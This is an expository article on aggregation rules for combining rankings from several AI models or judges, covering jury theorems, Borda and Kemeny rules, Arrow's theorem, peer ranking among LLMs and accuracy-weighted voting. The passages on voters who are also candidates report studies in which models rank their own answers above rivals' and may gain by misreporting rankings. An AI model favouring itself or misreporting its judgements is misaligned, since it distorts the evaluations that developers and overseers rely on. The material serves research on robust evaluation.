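# Combining conflicting answers from several AI systems or judges into a ranking

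## What it means to combine conflicting answers

When several AI models answer the same question, or grade the same set of answers, their results often conflict. Combining them requires an aggregation rule, a fixed procedure that turns several votes, scores or rankings into one answer or one ranking from best to worst. Economists, philosophers and computer scientists study such rules in social choice theory. Most of that theory developed around elections and committees, and much of it also applies to panels of AI models, though some of it fits awkwardly.

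Suppose someone asks several models how long cooked rice keeps in a refrigerator. One model answers "one day" (answer A), another "four days" (B), and another "a week" (C). Five other models form a panel of judges, where a judge is any model or person that grades or compares answers written by others. Three judges rank the answers A, B, C from best to worst, and the other two rank them B, C, A. Whether A or B should come first depends on the rule used to combine the rankings, and the reasons to choose one rule over another depend on what the ranking is for.

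### Inputs and uses

Sometimes the only input is the answers themselves. If three models answer "one day" and two answer "four days", a rule counts how many models gave each answer. Judges may instead give scores, say 9 out of 10 for answer A and 3 for answer B. They may also give pairwise comparisons, judging which of two answers is better without ranking all the answers. Or the models may supply arguments, such as "some bacterial spores survive cooking", and a rule then has to determine how far each argument counts for or against an answer. Some methods do this with an argument graph, a network with arguments as nodes and attacks and supports as links.

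Scores, rankings and pairwise comparisons carry different amounts of information. If one judge scores answers A, B and C as 9, 8 and 2, and another scores them as 9, 3 and 2, both produce the same ranking, even though the first thinks B is nearly as good as A and the second thinks B is poor. The scores can't be recovered from the ranking. Pairwise comparisons may not even produce a ranking, since a single inconsistent judge can prefer A to B, B to C and C to A.

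Rankings also have different uses. A program that has to show one answer to one user needs only the top-ranked answer. Developers also use judgements in training. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues, 2025) describes how, in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers fit a reward model, which predicts a score for each answer, to people's pairwise comparisons, and then adjust the language model so that its answers earn high scores. A bad ordering can therefore affect many later replies. A person who oversees AI systems may want a ranking to decide what to read first. The margins matter to them about as much as the order, because a 3–2 split over first place is a much stronger reason to look closer than a 5–0 result, and the list "A, B, C" doesn't show which occurred.

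### A fact or a compromise

The five judges may disagree about a matter of fact, such as how fast bacteria multiply in cold rice, or about something that is at least partly a matter of preference, such as how much risk a cook should run to avoid wasting food. Their rankings alone don't show which kind of disagreement it is.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* distinguishes an epistemic approach, which assesses a rule by how often its result matches the facts, from a procedural approach, which assesses whether the rule treats the voters fairly. The epistemic approach presupposes that a correct answer exists and that it would stay the same if the panel grew, talked things over or switched to another rule. Questions about bacteria or the validity of a proof easily meet that requirement, but the question of which of two poems is better may not.

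Moral and political questions fall somewhere in between. According to the encyclopedia's entry, even a standard that people construct for themselves can serve as the fact voters try to track, provided they construct it before the vote. A written grading guide is arguably such a standard for AI judges. In practice, the more common problem is an ambiguous question. An instruction such as "say which answer is better" doesn't specify whether the judge should report which answer is true or which one a user would like, so judges who read it differently are voting on different questions.

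### The jury theorem

The classic reason to expect truth from a vote is a theorem that the Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician and philosopher, published in 1785. Take a question with two possible answers, one of them correct, and let the majority decide. The theorem has two conditions. Under competence, every judge has the same chance *p* of being right, and *p* is greater than one half. Under independence, the correctness of one judge gives no information about the correctness of another. If both hold, the majority's chance of being right rises as the panel grows (counting odd sizes only, to avoid ties) and approaches certainty. For a panel of *n* judges that chance is

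$$P(\text{majority right}) = \sum_{k>n/2} \binom{n}{k}\, p^{k} (1-p)^{n-k}.$$

If three judges are each independently right 70% of the time, they are unanimously right with probability 0.343 and right by two votes to one with probability 0.441, so the majority is right 78.4% of the time. With nine such judges, the majority is right 90.1% of the time. If each judge is right only 40% of the time, majority voting lowers accuracy to 35.2% with three judges and 26.7% with nine.

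Both conditions are harder to meet than they look. Competence varies with the kind of question. Judges who are right 70% of the time overall may be right only 30% of the time on questions where the popular answer is wrong, and a majority of nine such judges, voting independently, would be right about one time in ten. Keeping the judges apart does not guarantee independence, either. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on jury theorems stresses that a secret ballot stops votes from influencing each other, but shared evidence and habits of thought still make judges right or wrong together.

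Later versions of the theorem therefore assume conditional independence, which usually means that, for a given true answer, knowing whether one judge erred doesn't help predict whether another did. Models with similar training data may well violate this assumption. These versions also require more competence of each judge, which must be right more than half the time both when the rice is safe and when it is not. A judge that calls all leftovers dangerous would fail this requirement, even though it might have an excellent overall record if most of the leftovers in the test were dangerous.

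The two-answer restriction is less serious. The same entry reports a result by Christian List and Robert Goodin for plurality voting, in which the option with the most votes wins, over any finite number of options. If each judge, independently and with the same probabilities, is more likely to pick the correct option than any particular wrong one, the winner is almost certain to be correct in a large enough panel, even if each judge is right less than half the time. Accuracy can rise slowly as the panel grows. If judges choose the right answer 40% of the time and each of two wrong answers 30% of the time, a panel of three that breaks three-way ties by lot is right only 42.4% of the time.

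### Four ways to read the same rankings

The jury theorem describes what happens under a fixed rule as the panel grows. Even with five judges and three possible answers, the choice of rule can change the result, as in the earlier example where three judges rank A, B, C and two rank B, C, A.

Plurality looks only at first places. A has three, B two and C none, so A wins.

The Borda count, named after Jean-Charles de Borda, uses each judge's whole ranking. With three options, each judge gives two points to their first choice, one to their second and none to their last. A gets 6 points from the three judges who rank it first and none from the two who rank it last. B gets 3 points from its three second places and 4 from its two first places, for a total of 7. C gets 2 points, so B wins.

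A Condorcet winner is an answer that beats every other answer in pairwise majority votes. Here, A is the Condorcet winner because it beats both B and C by three judges to two, while B beats C by five to zero. There may be no Condorcet winner, so the definition alone is not a complete rule for choosing an answer.

The Kemeny rule picks a whole order. For every possible order it counts the disagreements with the judges, one for each judge and each pair of answers that the judge ranks the other way round, and it returns the order with the fewest. Three answers allow six orders:

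| Order | Disagreements with the three A, B, C judges | Disagreements with the two B, C, A judges | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| B, A, C | 3 | 2 | 5 |
| B, C, A | 6 | 0 | 6 |
| A, C, B | 3 | 6 | 9 |
| C, A, B | 6 | 4 | 10 |
| C, B, A | 9 | 2 | 11 |

Kemeny returns A, B, C. It always puts a Condorcet winner first when there is one. It can require a lot of computation, since the number of possible orders grows very quickly (ten answers already allow 3,628,800). Phung and Hamel (2026) note in *Robust large-scale approximate solutions of the constrained Kemeny aggregation ranking problem* that finding the best order is NP-hard, which means that no known method does it quickly in every large case.

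The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Voting Methods* traces disputes like this one, over whether A or B should win, back to Borda and Condorcet. A has majority support, but two in five judges rank it last. No judge ranks B last, so B seems a defensible winner if the goal is a fair compromise between preferences.

The disagreement matters for training because the usual reward model in RLHF in effect orders answers by Borda count, according to a theorem by Siththaranjan and colleagues. Maura-Rivero and colleagues cite this theorem and use the same set of rankings as here, with colours in place of answers. A language model trained on these five judges' rankings would lean towards B, even though three of the judges put A first. This example is simplified because it assumes that training pushes nearly all the probability onto the highest-scoring answer, whereas developers normally add a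 penalty that keeps the model close to its earlier behaviour.

If the aim is truth, one can ask which order most probably produced the rankings. A simple model of this process, the Mallows model, assumes that one true order exists and that each judge independently reports a noisy copy of it. Each pairwise disagreement with the true order multiplies the probability of a report by some number *q* below 1. Phung and Hamel point out that under this model the Kemeny order is the maximum-likelihood estimate, the order that makes the observed rankings most probable. The likelihood of the five rankings is proportional to *q* raised to the total in the last column of the table, so the order with the smallest total has the highest likelihood whatever *q* is.

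If one accepts the model, this argument for Kemeny is decisive for choosing a whole ranking, but not for choosing the single best answer. Suppose all six orders are equally probable in advance and *q* is 0.5, so that the judges are fairly reliable. Adding up the probabilities of the orders that begin with each answer, A is the best answer with probability 57% and B with 42%. If *q* is 0.9 instead, so that the judges are close to guessing, A falls to 37% and B leads with 40%, because both orders that begin with B fit the votes tolerably well, while one order that begins with A fits well and the other fits badly. B, Borda's winner, is then the most probable best answer, even though the most probable whole order still starts with A.

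### Cycles and Arrow's theorem

Majority comparisons can fail to produce any order. Let three judges rank the rice answers as follows.

- Judge 1: A, B, C
- Judge 2: B, C, A
- Judge 3: C, A, B

Judges 1 and 3 prefer A to B, judges 1 and 2 prefer B to C, and judges 2 and 3 prefer C to A. Each judge is consistent, but the majority preferences form a cycle, so there is no Condorcet winner. Borda gives every answer 3 points, and Kemeny finds a three-way tie between the judges' own rankings, at four disagreements each. Maura-Rivero and colleagues argue that if developers trained a model on such comparisons, random noise in training would probably favor one answer for no good reason. They would prefer the model to respond with a maximal lottery, a set of probabilities over the answers that no other set beats on average in majority comparisons. This lottery gives a Condorcet winner probability one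 if there is one, and in this cycle it gives each answer one third. That is a sensible way to vary replies, but it doesn't help an overseer who needs a ranked list.

Some questions are less prone to cycles than others. The economist Duncan Black showed that majority comparisons always yield an order if the options lie along a line, every judge likes options less the further they lie from a favourite in either direction, and the number of judges is odd. The median judge's favourite comes first. Storage times lie along a line, and the original five judges fit Black's condition. Judge 3 in the cycle does not, because it prefers one day to four even though its favourite is a week. That would be an odd preference for a human voter, and in an AI judge it may just be an error.

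In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that, with three or more options, no rule for combining individual rankings into a collective ranking can satisfy a set of conditions that look modest. The version in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* (2014) has five conditions. The rule must accept any combination of rankings. It must always return an order, which may include ties but not cycles. If every judge ranks one answer above another, the collective ranking must do the same. No judge may be a "dictator", whose every strict preference the collective ranking follows regardless of the other judges. Finally, the collective order of two answers must depend only on how the judges rank those two, a condition called independence of irrelevant alternatives.

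Majority comparison fails because it can produce cycles. Borda violates independence. In the original five rankings, A overtakes B by 8 points to 7 if the two judges who ranked B, C, A switch to B, A, C, even though no judge has changed the order of A and B. Kemeny (with some fixed way of breaking ties) meets all the other conditions, so by Arrow's theorem it must violate independence too.

Rules that look at the whole ranking can also give judges a reason to misreport their views. If the two judges' true ranking were B, A, C, they could get B to the top under Borda by ranking A last. Borda reportedly replied to this objection that he had meant his scheme for honest people. *The Impossibility of Strategyproof Rank Aggregation* (Lederer, 2026) proves that the problem extends beyond Borda's rule. With five or more options and an even number of voters, every rule that treats voters equally and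 respects unanimity sometimes lets a voter gain by a false report. A voter gains if the final ranking has fewer pairwise disagreements with their true ranking than it would have had if they had reported honestly. This matters little for a judge with no stake in the outcome, but it might matter more for a model that grades its own answers or a rival's.

Arrow's theorem is about rankings, so it applies to a panel seeking the truth just as it applies to an electorate. A panel that combines rankings of three or more answers has to give up at least one of the theorem's conditions. But the theorem doesn't limit how often the result is correct. Arrow regarded the conditions as value judgements about citizens and their wishes, and a panel trying to establish a fact should be glad to give up some of them.

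Independence is the clearest example. In the Mallows model with very noisy judges (*q* = 0.9), if three judges rank A, B, C and two rank B, A, C, the probability that A is truly better than B is 52.6%. If the two judges rank B, C, A instead, the vote between A and B is still three to two, but the probability drops to 49.2%. A judge who puts C between B and A is less likely to have ranked B above A by mistake, so C's position is evidence about A and B, which any rule that satisfies independence must ignore.

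The ban on dictators is also doubtful here. Suppose a panel has one judge who is right 95% of the time and two who are right 60% of the time, all independent. On a two-answer question, their majority is right 81.6% of the time, so anyone who wants the truth should follow the good judge alone. This would be objectionable among citizens, who have a claim to equal influence, but it is hard to see why a weak judge would have such a claim.

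Philosophers disagree about how far Arrow's theorem applies in such cases. Jacob Stegenga has argued that it limits the ways of combining different kinds of evidence, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on the theorem. Eleonora Cresto and Diego Tajer have replied that evidence never comes in every possible combination, so the theorem's requirement that a method accept any combination of rankings does not apply. Their reply looks weaker for noisy AI judges, since noise can produce any ranking. The argument from accuracy does not depend on which side is right.

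Another way to avoid Arrow's impossibility result is to have judges grade each answer on a shared scale and order the answers by their median grade. This rule satisfies all of Arrow's conditions once they are restated for grades. Michael Morreau also proved a jury theorem for it. In a large panel, the median grade becomes almost certain to be correct, provided that, given the true grade, the judges err independently and with the same probabilities, and that their bias toward grading too high or too low is smaller than their chance of giving exactly the right grade. Both results require a scale that means the same to every judge. Morreau has also shown that if one judge's 7 may be another's 4, the grades can hold no more information than the rankings behind them, and a close relative of Arrow's theorem applies.

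## Voting on ranked answers

A single language model can supply all the votes. The model picks each word partly at random, so the same question can lead to different chains of reasoning and different answers. In self-consistency, a method from 2023, a program asks the model the same question several times, has it reason step by step each time, and returns the most common final answer, ignoring the reasoning. If four of eight responses end in "four days", three in "one day" and one in "a week", the program returns "four days". Researchers call this majority voting, although strictly it is plurality voting.

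When each response gives only its top answer, two responses that end in "one day" count the same, even if "four days" was a close second in one and never came up in the other. Wang, Wang and Huang (2025), in *Ranked Voting based Self-Consistency of Large Language Models*, instead prompt the model to give a ranked list in each response. Their prompt contains eight worked examples that compare the alternatives and end with a ranking such as "A > B > D > C". The model ranks all the options for a multiple-choice question, and for an open question it generates its own candidates, usually four or five, and ranks those.

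Three rules then combine the lists: the Borda count, instant-runoff voting and mean reciprocal rank. Instant-runoff voting counts first choices. If no answer has more than half of them, the answer with the fewest is dropped, and each list that had it on top counts toward its next remaining choice. This repeats until an answer has more than half. Mean reciprocal rank, a measure from research on search engines, gives an answer 1 for first place, 1/2 for second, 1/3 for third and so on, then averages these scores over the lists.

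Suppose eight responses to the rice question rank the answers as follows.

- Three responses: A, B, C
- Two responses: B, C, A
- Three responses: C, A, B

| Rule | A | B | C | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain vote | 3 | 2 | 3 | A and C tie |
| Instant-runoff, after B drops out | 3 | – | 5 | C |
| Borda (2, 1 and 0 points) | 9 | 7 | 8 | A |
| Mean reciprocal rank | 0.646 | 0.563 | 0.625 | A |

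Wang and colleagues use these ballots to illustrate instant-runoff, which elects C. The other two rules elect A. The rules can disagree because the ballots contain a majority cycle: A beats B by 6–2, B beats C by 5–3 and C beats A by 5–3. After B is eliminated, instant-runoff compares only A and C, while Borda also counts A's large win over B. Mean reciprocal rank falls between a plain vote and Borda in how much credit it gives for second place. With three answers, second place earns a quarter of the difference in score between last and first, compared with half under Borda.

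### How much the lists add

Wang and colleagues tested ten models on six datasets, with eight responses per question. Three datasets are multiple-choice: CommonsenseQA (everyday knowledge, 1,221 questions), ARC-Challenge (school science, 1,172) and AQUA-RAT (algebra word problems, 254). The open-ended ones are WikiData (facts, 300), Date Understanding (369) and Word Unscrambling (300). The table shows accuracy in percent, averaged over the six datasets.

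| Model | Majority voting | Instant-runoff | Borda | Mean reciprocal rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3.2-3B | 62.5 | 65.2 | 64.7 | 65.8 |
| Qwen-2.5-3B | 60.1 | 64.8 | 64.7 | 65.1 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 51.7 | 54.6 | 53.9 | 54.3 |
| Phi-3-4B | 67.7 | 69.3 | 68.6 | 69.5 |
| LLaMA-3-8B | 68.0 | 71.3 | 70.7 | 71.6 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 70.0 | 72.0 | 71.9 | 72.1 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 73.5 | 75.6 | 75.3 | 75.4 |
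| Phi-3-7B | 71.4 | 72.8 | 72.2 | 72.7 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 71.4 | 76.3 | 76.2 | 76.7 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 86.9 | 87.4 | 87.1 | 87.3 |

All three rules beat majority voting on average for each of the ten models. The average gain is 2.7 points for mean reciprocal rank, 2.6 for instant-runoff and 2.2 for Borda, so moving to ranked lists matters much more than which of the three rules is used. The gains vary by model and task. LLaMA-3-8B rises from 24% to 35% on Word Unscrambling but gains less than a point on school science. GPT-4 Turbo gains at most half a point, and its improvement under instant-runoff is only one question on AQUA-RAT and two on Word Unscrambling. All ten models date from 2024 or earlier, and stronger models would probably gain little on questions this easy.

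It is also unclear how much of the gain comes from the extra ranks, because the prompt changed too. A model that has to rank the options must consider each of them, which could improve its reasoning. Wang and colleagues checked this with LLaMA-3-8B by taking the top answer from a single ranked response. Accuracy didn't improve consistently, and on WikiData it fell, which suggests that the gain comes from the voting. But when they limited the lists on WikiData to one candidate, their method still beat majority voting. With one candidate per list, all three rules only count first choices, so something other than the extra ranks must explain that difference. It may be chance, since even full lists gave this model at most two more correct answers out of 300 on WikiData. The evidence from CommonsenseQA is clearer, because the ranked rules overtook majority voting there once the lists had two candidates,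 and accuracy kept rising as the lists grew to five.

The lower ranks help most when first choices are split. On CommonsenseQA, majority voting ended in a tie on 5.1% of questions and mean reciprocal rank on 2.3%. That difference alone is large enough to account for the 0.65 points that LLaMA-3-8B gained there. Ranked lists can also change the result when similar answers split the vote. One CommonsenseQA item reads "Dance can be elegant and specific, or you can just have fun and what?", and the options are "falling down", "trip", "fall down", "move around" and "celebrate". Three of eight responses put "falling down" first, two "move around" (the correct answer), two "celebrate" and one "trip". A plain vote picks "falling down". But the other five responses all rank "move around" above it, and instant-runoff elects "move around" by 5–3. Borda and mean reciprocal rank both tie "move around"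 with "celebrate" on the same eight lists.

A second place is weaker evidence than a first place, though. Wang and colleagues also tried approval voting, in which they counted first and second places equally. On the four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, average accuracy ranged from 0.5 points above majority voting to 1.7 points below. Qwen-2.5-7B lost 7.9 points on the algebra problems, perhaps because a model that has calculated one number has little basis for ranking the others.

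### Models that rank one another

Different models can also vote on each other's answers. In *LLMs Judge Themselves*, Gao, Liu and colleagues (2026) had three versions of GPT-4o and three Claude models answer the same questions. Each model then ranked all six answers, including its own, without ties. The answers appeared in random order and without the models' names. An aggregation rule combined the six rankings into one ranking per question. The questions came from seven public benchmarks and three new sets that GPT-4 wrote.

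The comparison covers eight aggregation rules, but several of them coincide when every ranking is complete. Sorting answers by average rank then gives the same order as Borda, as does Spearman aggregation, which minimises squared differences in position. Kendall–tau aggregation likewise matches the Kemeny rule (called Kemeny–Young in this paper). The other three rules are distinct. Copeland's method ranks answers by pairwise majority wins minus losses. Dodgson's method ranks them by the fewest swaps of adjacent answers in the judges' rankings needed to make each one the Condorcet winner. Instant-runoff ranks them by how long they survive elimination.

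On GenOverall, the general set that GPT-4 wrote, the Kemeny–Young rankings had an average correlation of 0.37 with the human ranking, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none. Kendall–tau and Copeland reached about 0.34, Dodgson and the best single judge 0.31, and Borda 0.30. Gao and colleagues recommend Kemeny–Young, which also leads the other rules on six of the seven public benchmarks. However, Kendall–tau is the same rule except when ranks are missing or orders tie, and Kemeny–Young leads it on GenOverall by about as much as it leads Copeland. Much of the advantage may therefore come from how the program handled missing ranks and ties. An appendix to the paper gives different figures for GenOverall, with Dodgson slightly ahead.

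Instant-runoff did worst, with a correlation of −0.15. With six voters and six answers, most answers get one first-choice vote or none, so ties largely determine the order of elimination. Random tie-breaking should give a correlation near zero, so the negative figure suggests a systematic problem, perhaps ties that always broke in the same direction. The rule worked well for Wang and colleagues, who needed only a winner.

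The "human ranking" in these figures is the leaderboard of Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two anonymous models. Nobody ranked the answers to these particular questions. If the weakest model wrote the best answer to one of them, judges who correctly ranked it first would correlate less with the leaderboard. Agreement over a whole dataset is therefore more informative. Gao and colleagues averaged the per-question rankings into one order of the six models, which contains 15 pairs. Kemeny–Young matched the leaderboard on 14 pairs for school mathematics and for creative writing, 13 for MMLU (general knowledge) and GPQA (hard science questions), and 11 for a set of Chinese exams. A random order would match 14 or more pairs less than 1% of the time, but 11 or more about 14% of the time.

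Gao and colleagues also ranked the models by their accuracy on the same questions. On three of the four benchmarks in this comparison that have reference answers, this ranking agreed with the leaderboard much less than peer ranking did. On MMLU it agreed slightly more, although the paper describes peer ranking as better throughout. Accuracy is a weak baseline here because fifty or a hundred questions can't reliably separate models of similar strength.

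### One incomplete ranking

The paper illustrates the difference between Kendall–tau and Kemeny–Young with six judges who rank models A to F. Five judges rank all six models, and one leaves out E and F. Kendall–tau returns C, B, A, D, E, F, and Kemeny–Young returns the same order except that A is ahead of B.

Kendall–tau, as Gao and colleagues implement it, needs complete rankings, so it discards the judge who skipped E and F. Three of the remaining five judges put B above A, and B comes second. Kemeny–Young keeps all the comparisons in the incomplete ranking, including one that puts A above B. That comparison makes the count 3–3, although Gao and colleagues write that it changes the majority. Both orders therefore have equally few disagreements, and only the tie-breaker puts A ahead.

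It still makes sense to use incomplete rankings, especially if judges see only some of the answers. In a separate test with six Qwen and DeepSeek models, Gao and colleagues had each judge rank three models instead of six, and agreement with the human ranking hardly changed.

### Voters who are also candidates

Each of the six models ranked its own answers along with the rest, and most ranked their own higher than the other models did. On IFEval, a test of following instructions, Claude 3.5 Haiku gave its own answers an average rank of 3.6, where 1 is best, while the other five models gave them 4.8. The newest GPT-4o gave its own answers 1.8, while the others gave them 2.8. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, however, ranked its own answers lower than the other models did on seven of the ten question sets.

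Gao and colleagues ran Kemeny–Young with and without the models' rankings of themselves to see whether aggregation removes the bias. The difference was negligible for Haiku on IFEval (5.36 with, 5.30 without), but the newest GPT-4o's own votes improved its average position on all ten question sets, by up to 0.42 places. On the mathematics questions that GPT-4 wrote, counting self-rankings put GPT-4o in first place instead of Sonnet. Neighbouring models also swapped places on three other sets.

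The pattern makes sense because one ballot matters only when the others are nearly even. If five other judges all prefer B to A, A's vote for itself changes nothing, but if they split 3–2 for B, it produces a tie. Aggregation protects well against a weak model that overrates itself, but less well against a strong model in a close race for the top. Removing self-rankings is easy and seems worth doing, though it doesn't remove the votes that the three GPT-4o versions cast for each other.

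Barring models from voting on their own answers doesn't make the vote impartial. *Agents-as-Peers* (2026), a study of models grading models, points out that a model's ratings of its competitors still affect its own relative rank. A model can therefore gain by placing its closest rival last.

### Strategic and biased ballots

A voting rule is strategyproof if no model can get a result closer to its true ranking by submitting a false one. Lederer's impossibility theorem shows that when six models rank six answers, no rule can be strategyproof if it also treats the models equally and respects unanimity. The same is true for four answers when the number of models is a multiple of four.

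Using an odd number of voters avoids the impossibility only in some cases. Strategyproof rules that meet both conditions exist for four answers with three or five voters. But with five or more answers and an odd number of voters, at least three, no strategyproof rule can meet both conditions and also rank X above Y whenever all voters but one do. With suitable tie-breaking, the Kemeny rule is strategyproof for up to three answers, but not for four or more.

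Lederer gives an example with five judges, whose true rankings are A, B, C, D; C, D, A, B; D, B, A, C; B, C, D, A; and A, D, C, B. The Kemeny rule returns D, A, B, C, which contradicts the fourth judge on four of the six pairs. Suppose that judge reports C, B, D, A instead. Three orders then tie for the fewest disagreements. If the tie-breaker favours C, the rule returns C, D, A, B, which contradicts the judge's true ranking on only three pairs, so the judge gets a better result by lying.

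The same lie moves B, the judge's true favourite, from third place to last. If B were the judge's own answer, a self-interested judge would not benefit from that. The theorem concerns voters who care about the whole order, but a model may only want its own answer on top.

The theorem also concerns voters who vote strategically, and Gao and colleagues' results can be explained without assuming that the six models did so. A model that sincerely overrates its own style of writing is reporting its true ranking in the theorem's sense. A strategyproof rule would give it no reason to misreport that ranking, so the bias would stay in the ballot. Dictatorship, for instance, is strategyproof and passes the dictator's bias into the result. For honest but biased judges, the important property of a rule is how far one distorted ballot can move the outcome.

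A rule that limits the rewards of lying can still let a single biased judge do great damage. Lederer measures manipulability by an incentive ratio, the largest factor by which a voter can, by lying, multiply the number of answer pairs on which the result agrees with its true ranking. For six answers, this ratio has no upper bound under Borda and lies between 9 and 15 under Kemeny. It is 4 under the Minimal Compromise rule, which orders answers by the worst rank that any voter gives them. But under that rule, an answer that five judges rank first and a sixth ranks last can't finish above any answer that nobody ranked last.

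Strategic voting would become a practical concern if developers trained models to do well in peer rankings, because training would reinforce whatever ballots raised a model's position, even without any intent by the model. For that situation, *Agents-as-Peers* suggests impartial mechanisms, under which a voter's ballot cannot affect its own chance of selection. In a simple version, a program splits the models into two groups at random, one group votes, and the winner comes from the other. However, the best model may land in the voting group, where it cannot win. *Impartial Selection with Predictions* (2025) studies how close such mechanisms can come to picking the best candidate and proposes testing them on the outputs of language models.

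Developers can also influence a ranking through their choice of which models to submit, for example by submitting several near-copies of one model. *Strategic Candidacy in Generative AI Arenas* (2026) proposes that each developer rank its own models. If that order contradicts the scores from users' votes, the models involved all receive the lowest score among them, so submitting extra copies brings little benefit.

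## Weighting votes by each model's accuracy

The voting rules so far give every model the same influence, even when some models are much more accurate than others. Equal votes can make a panel worse than its best member, as in the earlier panel of one 95% judge and two 60% judges. A weighted vote avoids this, and if the models err independently, the weights follow from probability theory.

### Log-odds weights

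Take a yes/no question whose two answers are equally likely in advance, and let model *i* be right with probability $p_i$ whichever answer is true. If the true answer is yes, every model that voted yes was right and every model that voted no was wrong. Under conditional independence, the probability of these votes is the product of $p_i$ for the yes voters and $1-p_i$ for the no voters. If the true answer is no, $p_i$ and $1-p_i$ change places. Dividing the first product by the second gives the odds that the answer is yes:

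$$\frac{P(\text{yes}\mid\text{votes})}{P(\text{no}\mid\text{votes})}=\prod_{i\text{ voted yes}}\frac{p_i}{1-p_i}\;\prod_{i\text{ voted no}}\frac{1-p_i}{p_i}.$$

Logarithms turn the products into sums. Each yes vote adds $\ln(p_i/(1-p_i))$ to the total, each no vote subtracts the same amount, and the answer is yes if the total is positive.

A model that is right 90% of the time has a weight of ln 9 = 2.20, and one that is right 60% of the time has a weight of ln 1.5 = 0.41. The 90% model outvotes five 60% models, whose weights total 2.03, but six outvote it with a total of 2.43. When all six oppose the 90% model, they are right with probability 56%.

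A panel of these seven models is right 79.3% of the time with equal votes and 90.1% of the time with log-odds weights. The best model alone is right 90% of the time, so nearly all of the benefit comes from stopping the weaker models from outvoting it.

A model that guesses at random has a weight of zero. A model that is right only 40% of the time has a negative weight, so a yes from it counts as evidence for no. If yes is more likely than no before any votes are counted, the logarithm of those prior odds is added to the total like another vote.

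With *K* options, the weight becomes $\ln\big((K-1)\,p_i/(1-p_i)\big)$. On a four-option question, the 90% model has a weight of 3.30 and a 60% model has a weight of 1.50, so it takes three 60% models that agree to outvote the 90% model. This is fewer than with two options because independent models rarely choose the same wrong option. The totals also rank the options, since the difference between two options' totals is the logarithm of the odds between those options.

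This version assumes that a model that errs is equally likely to pick any of the wrong options. Ai, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Majority Voting*, call the rule Optimal Weight and shuffle each question's options so that each model's errors are spread evenly across the letters A to D. Shuffling doesn't help when two models tend to choose the same wrong answer, because both will pick it whatever its letter. The formula still relies on conditional independence to rule that out.

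Ai and colleagues prove that, if the assumptions hold, no other rule using the same votes and accuracies is right more often. When all the models are equally accurate, the optimal rule is a plain majority vote. This supports using majority voting in self-consistency, where one model supplies all the votes. The weighted panel is also right more often than its best member, unless that member has at least as much weight as all the others combined, in which case the panel follows that member's vote.

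Conditional independence can fail merely because some questions are harder than others. Suppose two models always answer the same 70% of a set of yes/no questions correctly and answer the rest at random. Each is right 85% of the time, and both are right on 77.5% of the questions, compared with 72.3% if their errors were independent. Ai and colleagues extend their proof to this situation by assigning each model an ability and each question an easiness. A model's log-odds of answering a yes/no question correctly are its ability times the question's easiness, and the optimal weights are the abilities. Harder questions bring every model's accuracy closer to 50% but never below it, so the extension doesn't cover trick questions that most models get wrong.

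### Estimating accuracy without correct answers

Measuring accuracy directly requires an answer key. Without one, agreement between models can take its place. Two models agree on a yes/no question when both are right or both are wrong, so if their errors are independent, their rate of agreement $g_{ij}$ satisfies

$$2g_{ij}-1=(2p_i-1)(2p_j-1).$$

With three judges, there are three such equations and three unknown accuracies. Suppose judges 1 and 2 agree on 74% of the questions, judges 1 and 3 on 58%, and judges 2 and 3 on 56%. Then $(2p_1-1)^2 = 0.48 \times 0.16 / 0.12 = 0.64$, so judge 1 is right 90% of the time. The same calculation gives 80% for judge 2 and 60% for judge 3.

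When judges choose between two options, accuracies of 10%, 20% and 40% would produce the same rates of agreement between them as accuracies of 90%, 80% and 60%. Any method that works from votes alone therefore has to assume that the judges are mostly better than chance.

Philip Dawid and Allan Skene published the best-known method of this kind in 1979. The Dawid–Skene method estimates an error table for each judge, which lists, for each true answer, how often the judge gives each possible answer. The table can therefore describe a judge that reliably recognises unsafe rice but calls a lot of safe rice unsafe.

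Suppose the same three judges label 100 containers of rice as safe or unsafe, and half are safe. All three agree on 44 containers. Judge 1 disagrees with the other two on 12, judge 2 on 14 and judge 3 on 30. These are the expected counts if judges 1, 2 and 3 have accuracies of 90%, 80% and 60%.

1. Guess the labels. A program usually starts with the majority's answer for each container.
2. Estimate each judge's error table from the guessed labels. Judge 1 matches the majority on 88 containers, judge 2 on 86 and judge 3 on 70. If errors in both directions are equally common, judge 1's table has 88% for correct answers and 12% for errors in each row.
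3. Update the labels. The program multiplies the probabilities from the tables, as in the formula for the odds above, to get a probability for each label. Where judges 2 and 3 outvote judge 1, the majority's label now has a probability of only 66%.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 with these probabilities in place of firm labels until the numbers stop changing.

The first tables overstate the accuracy of judges 2 and 3 because their own votes helped form the majority. Later rounds correct this, and the estimates settle at 90%, 80% and 60%. Judge 1 then outweighs the other two combined (2.20 to 1.79), so the answers for the 12 containers where it disagreed with both change to its answer. Expected accuracy rises from 87.6% to 90%.

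Each round makes the observed votes at least as probable as before, but the result can still be wrong. If the majority is wrong on most questions, the program starts near the mirror-image solution and settles there, assigning low accuracies to the good judges. With few questions, a judge may never contradict the first guesses for one of the labels. Its table then contains a zero, which stays zero in every later round because the program multiplies by it. Adding a small constant to the counts prevents this.

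Shared errors are a worse problem, because they can make a wrong solution the best fit. Suppose judges 2 and 3 are copies of one model that is right 60% of the time. They agree on everything, so they always form the majority, and they agree with judge 1 on 58% of the questions. The method then estimates the copies' accuracy at 100% and judge 1's at 58%, although judge 1 is right 90% of the time. It reaches this result in the first round, and more questions won't change it.

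### Surprising popularity and its inverse

Ai and colleagues classify aggregation rules by the information they need. A plain vote uses only the answers to the current question. First-order information is each model's accuracy. Second-order information is how the models' answers relate to one another, such as how often model 1 answers B when model 2 answers C. Anyone can estimate second-order information from a large set of questions without an answer key.

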